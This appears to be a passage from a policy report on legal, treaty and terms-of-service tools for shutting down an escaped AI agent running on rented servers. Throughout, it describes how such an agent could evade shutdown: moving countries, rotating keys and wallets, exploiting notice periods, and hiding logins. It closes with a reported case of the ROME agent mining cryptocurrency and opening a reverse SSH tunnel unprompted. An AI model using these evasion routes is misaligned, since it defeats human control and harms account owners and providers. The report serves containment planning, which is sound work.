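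A French court has been more lenient towards Cloudflare. The broadcaster Canal+ asked for penalties of up to €1.55 million a day because 31 pirate sites were still accessible after blocking orders against Cloudflare. The Paris court refused on 17 September 2026. According to Clubic's *Canal+ réclamait 1,55 million d’euros par jour à Cloudflare*, Cloudflare must make a real effort to block the sites but is not responsible if they move to another company's network or reappear at a new address. A standing order therefore still applies to a site that has moved to another company only if it binds that company too.

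### Microsoft's cases and the court monitor

In its US cases against hacking groups, Microsoft mostly targets domain names. Hacked computers often look up a domain name to find the server that controls them, so taking over the name cuts them off from the server wherever it is. A registry keeps the master list of names for each ending, such as .com. The registries for .com, .net and .org are American, and those endings make up about a third of the names in the Italian data, so a US court could have disabled many of those names without help from the countries where the servers were.

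One of these cases concerned a Russian group that Microsoft calls Strontium and others call Fancy Bear. SC Magazine's *Judge rules Fancy Bear APT must forfeit malicious domains to Microsoft* reports that the judge told US registries to hand over any domains the group used to infringe Microsoft's trademarks or break into computers. Because the order defines the domains by their use, it can include ones registered later. A court-appointed monitor could approve action on new domains, so Microsoft did not have to start again before the judge each time.

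It is hard to establish how quickly the monitor approves requests. Microsoft said in August 2018 that it had used court orders 12 times in two years to take over 84 of the group's websites. That averages one action every two months and seven sites per action, but the figures don't show how long each approval took. The monitor would be about as fast as Piracy Shield if approvals took minutes, but no faster than a judge if they took a week.

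For comparison, a temporary order in ordinary proceedings can take a week. In a 2014 case against No-IP, a company that gives away domain names, Microsoft applied for one on 19 June without notifying the other side, and the court granted it on 26 June. Permanent orders take much longer. *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-2* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2021) concerned hackers whom Microsoft calls Thallium. The case began in 2019, a magistrate judge recommended a permanent injunction in November 2020, and the court adopted the recommendation in 2021, although nobody had objected to it. Claimants rely on temporary orders in the meantime.

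The three systems divide the work differently:

| System | Who proposes an entry | Who outside the applicant's side must approve it first | How long the entry lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premier League order | The League and its contractor | Nobody | A week, unless the server streams again |
| Piracy Shield | An authorised rights holder | Nobody | Until AGCOM removes it |
| Strontium case | Microsoft | The court's monitor | Permanently |

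### Stopping a machine instead of blocking it

A blocked server keeps running. This hardly matters with pirated football, because a stream that nobody can watch is worthless to the pirate, but an agent may not need visitors. In the invented case, the copy in country B connects to the mail company's computers itself, and blocks by household access providers in A might not affect those connections at all. Even a perfect block around A would leave the agent able to read mail held in other countries, pay its bills and start more copies. Blocking would be more effective against an agent that runs a fake bank website, and taking its domain name would be more effective still.

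Authorities rarely seize the servers themselves. The Italian minister cited 139,000 blocked sites, while in one of the main operations he described, investigators seized 24 servers, including two that the pirates had used in France and Germany.

To stop an agent's machine, a standing order would have to bind the companies that rent out servers, which far outnumber large access providers. The English order named six companies. The addresses that Sommese and colleagues studied belonged to 262 networks, and the 15 networks with the most addresses had only 58% of them. An Italian order to hosting companies at home could have reached only the 2.5% of addresses that were in Italy, while one that took effect throughout the EU could have reached 77%. Pirates had little reason to avoid the EU at the time, but more of them would probably leave if hosts there had to switch off their servers within 30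 minutes.

A provider can act more precisely than a network company because it knows which customer is using which machine. It can stop one customer without affecting others at the same address, which would prevent many of the errors found in Italy. But a mistaken shutdown does more harm than a mistaken block, because the customer's service stops for everyone in the world and any work in progress may be lost.

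### Describing software that changes

The League's contractor can recognize pirate streams of a match because they all show the same match. An agent has no equally reliable identifying sign. An order could identify it by a digital fingerprint of its weights file, but nobody can see the file from outside the server, and storing the weights less precisely or training the model a little further would change the fingerprint. If the agent runs a published model, the fingerprint would also match the files of many lawful customers. The agent might also install a different model on its next server, as in the Palisade experiments, and an order that described the first model would no longer match.

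It would be easier to describe what the agent does and what connects its servers. The judge's order might cover any server that logs in to the victims' accounts with passwords stolen in the original break-in, or that uses the same login keys, wallet or store of notes as a server already on the list. Investigators can test for these features, which stay the same when the agent rewrites its own code. The description would still apply if a human accomplice took over the operation, so nobody would have to prove that an AI was in charge.

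Each connection has weaknesses. Criminals sell stolen passwords to one another, so a second server using the same ones may belong to someone else, although a court would probably want to stop that server too. A careful agent could use new keys and a new wallet for each copy. A payment from a listed wallet does not prove that the recipient is part of the operation, since the agent also pays honest businesses.

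The English requirement that a server have no other substantial purpose would be a useful addition. Arnold relied on expert evidence that streaming servers are used for almost nothing else, because they need so much capacity and last such a short time. A machine that an agent has rented for itself would easily meet this requirement, but a hijacked company server would not, and switching it off would harm the company that owns it.

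The English order would not cover a spare server, because the contractor must first see it streaming. An order that covered any server sharing a key or an account with a listed one could cover a spare before the agent uses it, but the judge would have to accept that some of these servers will never have been used to harm anyone.

### Orders that reach beyond the border

A court order binds only those whom the court can punish, however well the judge describes the software. *Google v Equustek*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in June 2017, is the best-known attempt to extend a court's reach. Equustek, a small Canadian technology company, accused a former distributor, Datalink, of selling Equustek's product as its own and using Equustek's trade secrets to make a competing one. Datalink ignored several court orders, left British Columbia and continued selling online from an unknown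 location.

At Equustek's request, Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from the results of its Canadian search site. Datalink moved the material to new pages. A court in British Columbia then ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites, including all their pages, from its results worldwide. This was a limited standing order, since it covered later pages on the listed sites but not new sites. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld it by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that Google did business in the province, that an order limited to Canada would not prevent the harm, and that Google could ask the court to change the order if obeying it would break another country's law.

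In November 2017 a federal court in California granted Google a preliminary injunction that barred Equustek from enforcing the Canadian order in the United States. The court found that the order conflicted with a US statute that protects online companies from liability for what others publish. Google then asked the court in British Columbia to withdraw its order. In 2018 that court refused, because the American decision did not forbid Google to comply. The order therefore remained binding in Canada, where Google had a business to protect.

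A standing order from country A could work in the same way against a provider with customers or property in A. Otherwise the courts in B would have to help enforce it, and they may refuse, as the Californian court did. That court's reason might not apply to an agent, because ending a server rental to someone who is breaking into accounts has little to do with publishing. But a court in B could still object that the order was made without hearing the provider or its customer.

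The Lazio court considers harm in Italy enough to justify an order to any company in the world. That allows AGCOM to issue the order under Italian law, but it cannot make a foreign company obey. TecnoAndroid questions how many foreign companies will comply, and in 2025 Sommese and colleagues knew of only one public directory service, Google's, that had begun to. The Equustek order also left Datalink's websites online and only made them harder to find, which would not hinder an agent that doesn't need people to find it.

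### Acting without a hearing

Courts normally hear a person before they interfere with that person's property or business. A standing order authorises the interference before anyone knows whom it will affect. The judge can hear arguments about how the order describes the servers it covers, but not about a particular server, and a customer using one learns of the decision when the service stops. A hearing afterwards may come too late for a small company.

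The No-IP case shows how large the effects can be even when a judge approves the list. The order put Microsoft in charge of 23 No-IP domains, under which the company gave free addresses to the public. In Techdirt's *Dangerous Ruling*, No-IP complains that this affected millions of innocent users and that the company had no chance to respond beforehand. Microsoft held that No-IP had done too little about abuse despite repeated public reports. Part of the problem was the order's breadth. Piracy Shield has also listed many names under a No-IP domain, about 4% of its total, but it lists them individually, so it does not affect everyone who uses the domain.

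Cloudflare is trying to overturn a fine, which gives it a reason to object to Piracy Shield, but Sommese and colleagues found independently that hundreds of owners had suffered for months. Cloudflare does overstate its case in one respect, because since October 2024 an owner has been able to ask AGCOM to lift a block, and AGCOM must decide within five days. This helps few people because the list is secret and owners do not know they are on it.

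An expiry date would correct many errors without requiring anyone to complain. If entries in Piracy Shield lapsed after a week, as they do in England, most mistaken blocks would last days instead of the average of 320. Sommese and colleagues suggest that fixed time limits are probably why France's older system attracted few complaints. Expiry is less useful for shutdowns, because a provider that has deleted a customer's machine cannot bring it back a week later. The order should therefore require providers to suspend the machine and keep its contents. Microsoft makes a similar request in a legal notice about the malicious programs Amadey and StealC, asking companies to isolate and preserve the material on the domains while the case continues.

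A log of who added each entry, when and on what evidence would let a court check the system afterwards. Sommese and colleagues go further and want AGCOM to notify owners at once and publish the list as soon as each block takes effect. The English court has instead delayed notices, because pirates used early warnings to escape. Secrecy matters less for a shutdown, because any agent that monitors its servers will notice when one stops. Only the features that investigators use to find the agent's other servers need to stay secret.

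Appeals have to be fast because five days offline is a long time for a business. A judge on duty could hear urgent complaints within a day, but only real customers will make them. An agent without an owner has nobody to complain on its behalf, and a customer who never receives the notice won't know to complain, so a lack of complaints does not show that an entry was right. This is why Arnold's insistence on testing an order that nobody opposed is important. A monitor who checks each entry, as in the Strontium case, offers similar protection but takes some time.

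Having to compensate people harmed by a wrongful order gives the applicant a reason to be careful. English courts commonly make someone who obtains a temporary injunction promise to pay for losses if the injunction proves wrong, and US courts can require a deposit. Under the Italian law, the rights holder is responsible for the accuracy of its requests. But a mechanic who loses a few customers because their site is wrongly blocked is unlikely to sue a football league. It would be easier to claim a fixed sum for each day offline from a fund the applicant had paid into beforehand. Public authorities often do not have to promise compensation, so a standing order obtained by the police would need a special rule.

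These measures answer most of the objection when the interference is short and reversible, as it is in England, but less of it when a mistake destroys data or stops a hospital's computers. A reasonable rule would let investigators add ordinary rented machines on their own authority and require a monitor's approval for shared machines and essential services.

### How much time a standing order saves

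The first server always has to go through the full procedure, because the judge needs evidence of harm and a description of the servers to be covered before making a standing order. For each later server, a check that it fits the description takes the place of a new domestic order. Discovery, attribution, finding the provider and execution are still necessary, as is recognition abroad unless the provider is within the court's reach.

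In the table below, getting an urgent order takes one day, mutual legal assistance takes 300 days, and the provider acts within 30 minutes. The check against the description takes no time, which is optimistic.

| Later server | Response time without a standing order | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Provider within reach; investigators trace the server in an hour | 25.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Provider within reach; they need nine days | 10 days | 9 days |
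| Provider in B, which requires a formal request each time; nine days | 310 days | 309 days |
| As above, but a court in B has made a standing order of its own | 310 days | 9 days |

In the first row, an agent that relies on one server at a time and needs an hour to replace it would be online 60% of the time, down from 96%. If each move also carries a 5% risk of ending the operation, it would last about two days on average instead of 22. In the second row, the agent is online more than 99% of the time in either case. A monitor who took a day to approve each entry would cancel the gain in both rows.

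Football is close to the first row because pirates need an audience. They have to make their streams easy to find at a time everyone knows in advance, so the League can look for them just as viewers do. An agent that reads stolen mail doesn't need an audience, so it belongs in the second row unless victims or providers can spot a resemblance between its later servers and its first server.

The approach in the last row would save the most time, but the agent can respond by moving to country C, where the authorities may need another ten months to obtain recognition. National standing orders would therefore work best if several countries made them before the agent arrived. To do that, their governments would have to agree on a description and on whose evidence to trust.

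## Emergency protocols agreed in advance

Governments could use an emergency protocol to settle in advance what national standing orders leave open, such as whose evidence to trust. A complete protocol has six parts:

1. A trigger: the facts that put the protocol into effect.
2. A decision-maker: the official or body that judges whether those facts are present.
3. Contact points: people at each authority and company who can receive a message at any hour.
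4. Permitted acts: what the participants may do, such as suspending a machine.
5. A deadline for each act.
6. A later review, in which somebody independent can reverse the decision.

Many protocols only help participants share information, and each participant then decides whether to act. Others oblige a company to act. In the invented case, an information-sharing protocol could get the evidence to the police in country B within an hour, but the server would keep running until someone with legal power over the provider chose to use that power.

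### An order that crosses a border in an hour

*Regulation (EU) 2021/784* already lets an authority in one EU member state make a company in another act within an hour. It covers terrorist content, such as material that incites attacks or explains how to make explosives. Since June 2022 it has applied to services that store material for their users and show it to the public, such as social networks and video sites.

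An authority that finds such material fills in a standard form with its exact web address, the reasons for removal and an electronic signature. It sends this removal order to the contact point that every hosting company must have. The company then has one hour from receipt to delete the material or block access to it in all member states, and must report when it did so. If the order contains an obvious error, or a technical fault outside the company's control prevents removal, the hour starts once that problem is solved. Nobody in the company's own state has to approve the order first, so cross-border recognition does not delay the response.

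An authority that has never sent a company a removal order must explain the procedure and deadlines at least 12 hours before sending the first one, so the first removal can take 13 hours. The authority may skip this notice in an emergency, such as an imminent threat to someone's life.

If the same rule applied to rented servers, an agent could gain those 12 hours at every move by choosing a provider that had never received an order. An agent that needs an hour to replace a server would then be online 93% of the time instead of 50%, leaving aside the time to find each server. The 12 hours are only a minimum, so the authorities could prevent this by sending the explanation to every provider long before any incident.

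Review comes after the removal. The issuing authority sends a copy of the order to its counterpart in the company's home state, which has 72 hours to check it for serious or manifest breaches of the regulation or of fundamental rights. The company and the user who posted the material also have 48 hours to request a check, and the home authority must then decide within 72 hours. If it finds a breach, the order lapses and the company must restore the material at once. A mistaken removal can therefore last about five days even if everyone meets the deadlines. The issuing authority may also order secrecy for six weeks and extend it for another six. The removal can then last much longer, because the user may not know there is anything to challenge.

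Companies must keep removed material for six months, partly so that they can restore it. The member states set the penalties. A company that systematically or persistently fails to meet the one-hour deadline can face a penalty of up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, twice the maximum under the e-Evidence Regulation. A company based outside the EU that serves users there must appoint a legal representative, and if it does not, any member state may penalise it.

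### How the one-hour rule has worked

By the end of 2023, the European Commission (2024) knew of at least 349 removal orders, from only six member states. Germany's federal police issued 482 in 2024 and 245 in 2025, according to *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026) by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. The regulator attributes the fall to companies removing more material after referrals, which are requests without legal force that the police usually send before an order.

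Heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026) reports that 203 of the 245 German orders went to companies outside Germany, and that 0.8% of all the orders, or about two, were not carried out. Compliance was high even though many of these companies had presumably left the material online after a referral. However, the figure does not show how many companies met the one-hour deadline.

Other countries use the power much less. Irish police issued only one order in 2025, their first, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*. X's *TERREG Report 2025* lists three accounts and 12 posts removed after such orders. Even so, the German figures show that authorities can routinely send compulsory orders across borders without a formal request each time. Mutual legal assistance takes months because of a procedure that states chose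 and can replace with a faster one.

This speed creates a risk that companies will remove legitimate material. FRA, the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, interviewed 62 experts, including officials who issue the orders and staff of companies that receive them, and reported that interviewees in every professional group acknowledged this risk. Companies cannot contest an order before carrying it out, and FRA found that small companies in particular are likely to defer to the authority's judgement. The definition of terrorist content also includes glorifying terrorism, which is hard to separate from radical but lawful opinion. FRA does not claim that its interviews are representative, and they do not show how often companies remove legitimate material.

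FRA also found that authorities often prefer referrals because they are more practical. But referrals lack the safeguards that come with an order, and a company that expects an order to follow may comply without examining the referral closely.

No company had challenged an order by the time the Commission reported on the regulation in early 2024, according to the legal journal eucrim. This is weak evidence that the orders were correct, because a company that disobeys risks a fine and gains little from going to court over one user's post.

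The one-hour protocol has also taken years to set up. Member states had until June 2022 to name their authorities, but only 23 of the 27 had done so by the end of 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against 22 states for incomplete compliance. The Commission's first report came more than eight months late, as the digital rights group EDRi (2024) complained. An evaluation due in June 2024 was still unfinished in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026).

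Authorities could not use this regulation against the agent in the invented case, because an agent that reads stolen mail publishes nothing. Cloud infrastructure services also fall outside its scope in principle, according to eucrim's *Regulation addressing the dissemination of terrorist content passed*. Governments could copy the procedure into a law on rented servers, but they would have to change what the order requires. X, for example, complies by hiding material from users in the EU, which leaves it visible elsewhere, whereas a server provider would have to stop the agent's machine completely.

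### Protocols that coordinate without compelling

Two other EU arrangements deal with cyberattacks, which are closer to what a harmful agent does. Neither gives anyone new power over a provider.

| | Terrorist content regulation | Police protocol | Cyber crisis blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Terrorist content shown to the public | A major cyberattack of suspected criminal origin | An incident too large for one member state, or with a significant impact on two |
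| Main participants | National authorities and hosting companies | Police forces and Europol | Cybersecurity agencies, crisis managers and ministers |
| Deadline for a company | One hour | None | None |
| Binding on companies | Yes | No | No |

The EU created the police protocol after the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017. Riehle's *EU Law Enforcement Emergency Response Protocol* lists seven possible stages, from detecting and classifying an attack to drawing up a joint plan, investigating and closing the case. The protocol also provides secure channels and 24-hour contact points. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *New EU Protocol Preps for X Border Cyber-Attacks*, Europol called it a tool to support police forces. If the joint plan requires shutting down a server, police in the server's country still have to rely on their own law.

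The protocol excludes incidents caused by human error or system failure, which could make it hard to apply to an escaped agent. The agent's break-ins would look criminal at first, so the police could start the procedure. If they then learned that the agent had escaped through a developer's mistake and that nobody was directing it, the case might no longer qualify, although the harm would be the same.

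The Council of the European Union's *EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025) is broader because it covers large incidents whatever their cause. Under the blueprint, national response teams share technical information, a network of crisis managers assesses the consequences, and ministers decide on the political response. Member states can also request help from a reserve of incident-response services, which should arrive within 24 hours. The reserve could help victims recover, but it would not stop a server in another country.

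The blueprint is a recommendation, so a state that ignores it breaks no law. Each network decides whether to activate, and break-ins affecting a few hundred people might not be serious enough. The networks have until June 2027 to agree on a common scale of severity, and until they do, two countries may rank the same incident differently. They have until the end of 2027 to agree on secure communication tools with the EU institutions.

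### What exists for AI

The arrangements made specifically for AI by late 2026 mostly concern reporting. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets different reporting deadlines for different kinds of harm. California and New York have their own reporting laws for developers of the most advanced models.

| Rule | Deadline for a first report |
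|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice, a death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice, other serious harm, such as to health or property | 15 days |
| California | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
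| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours |

None of these rules lets the authority that receives the report order a provider to disable a server. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this does not stop a copy that has already escaped.

The deadlines also start only when the developer knows about the incident. A company that publishes its weights may never learn that an agent is using them to read people's e-mail. In California, a loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, although the law separately covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A developer there might not have to report the e-mail break-ins in the invented case.

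The United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, Axios reported. A warning sent through the channel could help a government learn sooner that a harmful server is on its territory. The announcements gave neither government power over servers in the other country, so each would have to act under its own law. By early October neither had reported using the channel, though they might well keep such messages secret.

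The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House that month covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary and does not give anyone the power to disable a server. Some of the six companies rent out computing power and could suspend a customer without relying on the accord.

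It remains unclear which agency would be responsible for stopping an escaped agent. Cybercrime police can investigate, seize machines and use their existing foreign contacts, but they may know little about how AI models behave. Government institutes that test AI have that knowledge but generally lack police powers. Armed forces can act abroad, but doing so against a server in a friendly country would be a serious step. If the agent paid its bills with honest freelance work, assigning responsibility would be even harder, because there might be no crime to investigate.

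*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a similar gap. According to the study, agents on the open internet operate with no central governing authority, and some of the risks are not any existing actor's responsibility. The study assumes that an organisation is responsible for at least one of the agents involved, which may not be true after an escape.

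*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report by the American research institute RAND, recommends that governments and developers work out in advance how to detect a loss of control, whom to alert and how to contain it. These proposals would supply much of what an emergency protocol needs, but a government would still have to pass a law before its officials could give orders to providers.

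Another RAND paper from 2025, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what governments could do if an AI had already spread around the world. The options include shutting down the internet, damaging electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions, and using other AI systems to hunt it. Any of them might fail, and the first two would themselves do enormous damage. Wrongly suspending a few servers for a day would do far less harm, which is a good reason to prepare to act while there are still only a few copies.

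### An illustrative protocol for three countries

Suppose that countries A, B and C have joined the following protocol and passed the laws it requires. No such agreement exists.

- **Trigger:** A rented server is taking part in a break-in that is still going on, and evidence such as a shared login key links it to a server in another member country.
- **Decision-maker:** A duty officer in each country decides about the servers in that country.
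- **Contact points:** Every authority and provider has someone available day and night.
- **Permitted acts:** The provider suspends the machine, preserves its disk and memory, and freezes the customer's account. Nobody may delete the contents, or read them without a warrant.
- **Deadline:** The provider acts at the exact time stated in the order, an hour after the order is sent.
- **Review:** A judge in each country decides within 72 hours of the suspension, or within 24 hours of a complaint by the customer. The suspension ends if the judge does not approve it.

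The trigger does not require proof that the software is an AI agent or that nobody is directing it, because establishing this could take days, as it did after the Hugging Face break-in.

The table follows one case, with assumed times. The eight hours for the connection records are the emergency limit in the e-Evidence Regulation.

| Hours after the report | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A mail company reports that a server in A is logging in with stolen passwords |
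| 1 | The duty officer in A confirms this and asks the provider for the server's connection records, but leaves it running |
| 9 | The provider delivers the records |
| 11 | Investigators find linked servers in B and C |
| 12 | The duty officers in B and C check the evidence and agree to act |
| 12.5 | The three officers send orders that all state the same time |
| 13.5 | All three providers suspend their machines |
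| 85.5 | The judges' time for review runs out |

Under the emergency protocol, the steps after investigators find the foreign servers take two and a half hours, whereas a formal request would take about ten months. If the mail company noticed the break-ins only after nine days, the total response time would be about 9.6 days instead of 309. Discovery would then account for 94% of the response time, so faster duty officers would hardly shorten it.

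The orders state an exact time because a one-hour deadline, like the one for terrorist content, would give the agent time to redeploy. If each provider could act at any point within the hour, one might suspend its machine 50 minutes before another. An agent with a funded account elsewhere could start a replacement in ten minutes.

Leaving the server in A running for 13.5 hours does harm, because the agent keeps reading people's mail. If the agent were attacking a hospital, the duty officer might reasonably suspend the server at once, even if the other copies then escaped.

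The agent might also start a new copy after investigators have drawn up their list. If each of the three copies starts another every ten days on average, the chance of a new one appearing in the last two and a half hours before the providers act is about 3%. But if the number of copies doubled every hour, there would be about 17 by then, and the protocol would fail. The protocol also requires all three providers to act on time. If each has an independent 95% chance of doing so, all three will succeed 86% of the time.

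### False alarms, misuse and missing members

Countries may disagree about whether a trigger has occurred, particularly if its definition includes a word like "rogue" or "uncontrolled". The dispute over glorification shows how a vague term makes decisions unpredictable even within the EU. A trigger based on logins and shared keys is easier to check, but it misses an agent that leaves no visible link between its servers. The authorities would have to deal with those servers one at a time.

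False alarms could be common, because real cases are likely to be rare. Suppose the three countries receive 1,000 reports a year, of which ten are real. If a duty officer recognises 95% of the real cases and wrongly accepts 2% of the others, the officer approves about ten real cases and 20 false ones, so two-thirds of the suspensions are mistakes. Requiring a second officer with the same error rates to agree reduces the share of mistaken suspensions to about 4%, if the two make their mistakes independently. In practice both would read the same file, and an error in it might mislead them both, so the second officer should check the original logs.

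A government could also use the protocol against its opponents, for example by claiming that a newspaper's server was part of an attack. The EU regulation allows the company's home state to cancel an order, but only after the removal. In the illustrative protocol, the officer in B has to agree before anything happens there. This takes an hour in the example, but it prevents A from shutting down a server in B by itself. The ban on reading the machine's contents also makes the protocol less useful for spying. These safeguards are weaker if the governments of A and B want to silence the same newspaper, because then only the judges could stop them.

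States that distrust each other are unlikely to accept even this. The United States and China might instead agree to exchange warnings and let each side decide what to do about servers on its own territory. This would be slower and less certain, but a warning sent within an hour would still be better than a formal request.

An agent could avoid the protocol by moving to a country that has not joined. A few such countries may be enough to keep the agent running, as in the model with unresponsive providers. The EU regulation reaches some companies outside the EU because they want customers there, but other providers have no such reason to obey.

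A country's absence from a protocol matters more if its providers have the hardware the agent needs. For the largest models, a protocol among the countries with most of the world's AI processors would be more useful than one signed by a hundred other countries.

A protocol that nobody has practised may fail for trivial reasons, such as an outdated telephone number. Europol tested the EU police protocol on 31 October 2019 in an exercise with 20 investigators and security experts. *Cyber-Attack Simulation Exercise* (Riehle, 2019) describes it as the first exercise of its kind for law enforcement. *CyLEEx19*, an account by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, lists two banks and a security company among the participants. The 2025 blueprint calls for a yearly programme of exercises that also involves private companies.

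A test for rented servers would have to include the providers. An authority could send a practice order to every contact point at three in the morning and count how many answer within the hour. It could then place harmless test software on servers in three countries, let it start replacement copies, and check whether the participants can find every copy and suspend them all at the same time. An authority that issues one removal order a year, as Ireland's did in 2025, needs such exercises much more than Germany's police, who get regular practice from hundreds of real orders.

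## Providers acting under their own terms of service

A provider can switch off a machine it owns without an order from anybody. Customers accept its terms of service when they open an account, and these normally allow the provider to suspend them for misuse. The contract applies wherever the customer is. If a victim in country A complains, a provider in country B can stop the agent the same day without involving a court or ministry. This removes the two legal stages from the response time, an order at home and recognition abroad, but someone still has to notice the harm, find the provider and persuade it to act.

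### What the contracts allow

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, may suspend a customer "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's activity is a security risk to anyone, could make someone liable or could be fraudulent (AWS, 2026). Giving notice causes no delay, because an e-mail counts as received when AWS sends it. AWS may also end a contract at once to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities". The requests need not come from the customer's own government, so the police in A could in principle get a server shut down just by asking.

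AWS takes longer to act on other problems. If it believes that a customer's content breaks the law or infringes someone's rights, its service terms provide for it to notify the customer, and it may remove the content if the customer has done nothing after two business days. AWS can also end any contract without giving a reason, but only with 30 days' notice.

| Ground | Earliest action by AWS | Example |
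|---|---|---|
| Security risk, possible liability or possible fraud | At once | An agent that breaks into e-mail accounts |
| Unlawful or infringing content | Two business days after notice | A server that only stores stolen weights |
| None needed | 30 days after notice | An agent that harms nobody and pays its bills |

Only the first ground is fast enough to be useful against an agent with a funded account elsewhere. Such an agent can restart within minutes, while a notice period of two business days that starts on a Friday afternoon ends on Tuesday afternoon. AWS could probably also use the first ground against stolen weights, since storing them may make someone liable.

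Smaller companies have similar powers. EDIS, an Austrian host, suspends accounts for phishing, malware, cryptocurrency mining and network attacks, including port scans, which probe other computers for a way in. The German company myLoc, in a 2024 version of its *Terms of service for products*, reserves the right to block a server "immediately without further notice" for mining or for scanning other networks, and it assumes that the customer acted deliberately. Informaten, a small provider, has more cautious *terms and conditions*, which let the customer comment before the company takes any permanent measure, unless there is imminent danger or another overriding reason.

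None of these rules mentions software that no person controls. AWS's acceptable use policy (2021) bans illegal activity, spam and attacks on other people's systems, whoever or whatever carries them out. The omission rarely matters, because AWS holds the customer responsible for everything that happens in the account, authorised or not. Nitrado, a German company known for game servers, stated more directly in its 2024 terms that it could suspend a server even if the customer was not to blame, for example because an outsider had taken over the server.

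### Whether a provider may stop an escaped model

In an online discussion of AI systems that escape and support themselves, one participant asked whether AWS's administrators would have the legal right to shut down such a system, especially if the account holder was cooperating with it. They would if the agent was breaking into e-mail accounts. AWS can suspend the account in that case whether the holder helped, objected or knew nothing.

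The harder case is an agent that runs a published model, earns its money honestly and pays on time. AWS has no rule against this, but it can still end the contract with 30 days' notice. It may be able to act faster if the agent opened the account by itself, because customers declare at sign-up that they can legally enter into contracts, and software is not a legal person, so the agent's declaration was false. This ground does not apply if a human holds the account. It may also not apply if the customer is a company, and some American legal scholars argue that a limited liability company can be set up to run without any human members.

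It is less certain that AWS would use these rights. Other participants expected its staff to react quickly to a customer who commits crimes or doesn't pay, but to react much less to a warning that a paying customer is an escaped AI. A sceptic of the whole scenario replied that such agents would live at the fringes of society and constantly fight off attempts to detect them and shut them down. This is plausible for an agent that steals passwords, because every theft gives somebody a reason to complain. An agent doing honest freelance work gives people far fewer reasons to complain, and its provider has no duty to look for it.

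### From an abuse report to a suspension

Suppose the mail company traces the break-ins to a server at Hetzner, a large German provider. It can file a report through an online form in German or English. According to Hetzner's *Digital Services Act*, a notice named after the EU law it implements, the following then happens to a report of illegal content:

1. Hetzner tells the customer about the report and asks for the content to be removed and for a written explanation by a certain deadline.
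2. If the customer doesn't reply in time, an automatic reminder goes out.
3. An employee checks the content by hand.
4. Hetzner may then lock the server's network address.
5. The lock remains until the customer removes the content or sends an explanation.

Notifying the customer and setting a deadline before locking the server works well for the many customers whose websites have been hacked and who want to fix the problem. An agent, however, learns of the complaint from the notice and has until the deadline to start a replacement server elsewhere. It can also write a plausible explanation within seconds, which may delay the lock or get it lifted. The employee who checks the server may find nothing wrong, because a server can be used to read stolen mail without publishing anything.

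The mail company can improve its chances by sending log excerpts showing the server's address, the exact times and the accounts accessed. It can also ask the provider to suspend the machine before telling the customer. AWS's terms would allow this in practice, since AWS can send the notice and suspend the account in the same minute.

### How long removal takes

The best measurements of removal times are old and concern phishing. In Moore and Clayton's 2007 study, ordinary phishing sites lasted a median of 20 hours. If each of an agent's servers lasted that long and took an hour to replace, the agent would be online 95% of the time.

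An agent's server would probably last longer than a phishing site from the same period. A provider's employee can confirm a phishing complaint by opening the page, but has only the victim's logs to check a complaint about stolen mail. If the agent does no visible harm, perhaps nobody will complain, and then even a provider that answers every complaint within an hour would not take the server down any sooner.

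In a more recent case, in June 2024, the security firm Permiso deliberately leaked one of its own AWS access keys to see who would use it. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that AWS found the key and warned Permiso the same day, but did not quarantine it until 1 August, 37 days after the experiment began. The heaviest use, more than 75,000 prompts in two days, started about 40 days after the leak, so the quarantine does not seem to have prevented it.

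AWS replied that its services had worked as designed and that the researchers had deliberately ignored good security practice. This is a fair defence, because a real customer would normally cancel a leaked key after the warning. But a provider can't rely on the customer to act on a warning when the customer is the one doing the harm.

Customers act quickly when they are paying for the misuse. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes criminals who break into companies' cloud accounts to run AI models at the companies' expense. One of them made over 500,000 calls to models in less than eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. The service that resold this access had several outages, probably because victims discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys.

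An agent using a stolen account would have the same problem. It could keep its access longer by spending little or by creating a second login in the victim's account. One group of intruders created such a login and disguised it as a billing tool. An agent that pays for its own account avoids the risk of a victim noticing the charges.

### The firewall and the ROME agent

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, gives the clearest public example of a cloud service detecting an AI agent's activity. The team was training ROME, an agent that writes and runs code, on Alibaba Cloud servers. Early one morning, the cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

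The team first took the violations for an ordinary security problem, such as a wrong setting or an intruder, but they came back irregularly over several training runs. The researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their own records and found that the suspicious traffic always occurred while the agent was running code. The agent had used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the network through which an outside computer can get back in. Nobody had told it to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks. The researchers then tightened the restrictions on the model and changed its training, Axios reported in March 2026 in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*.

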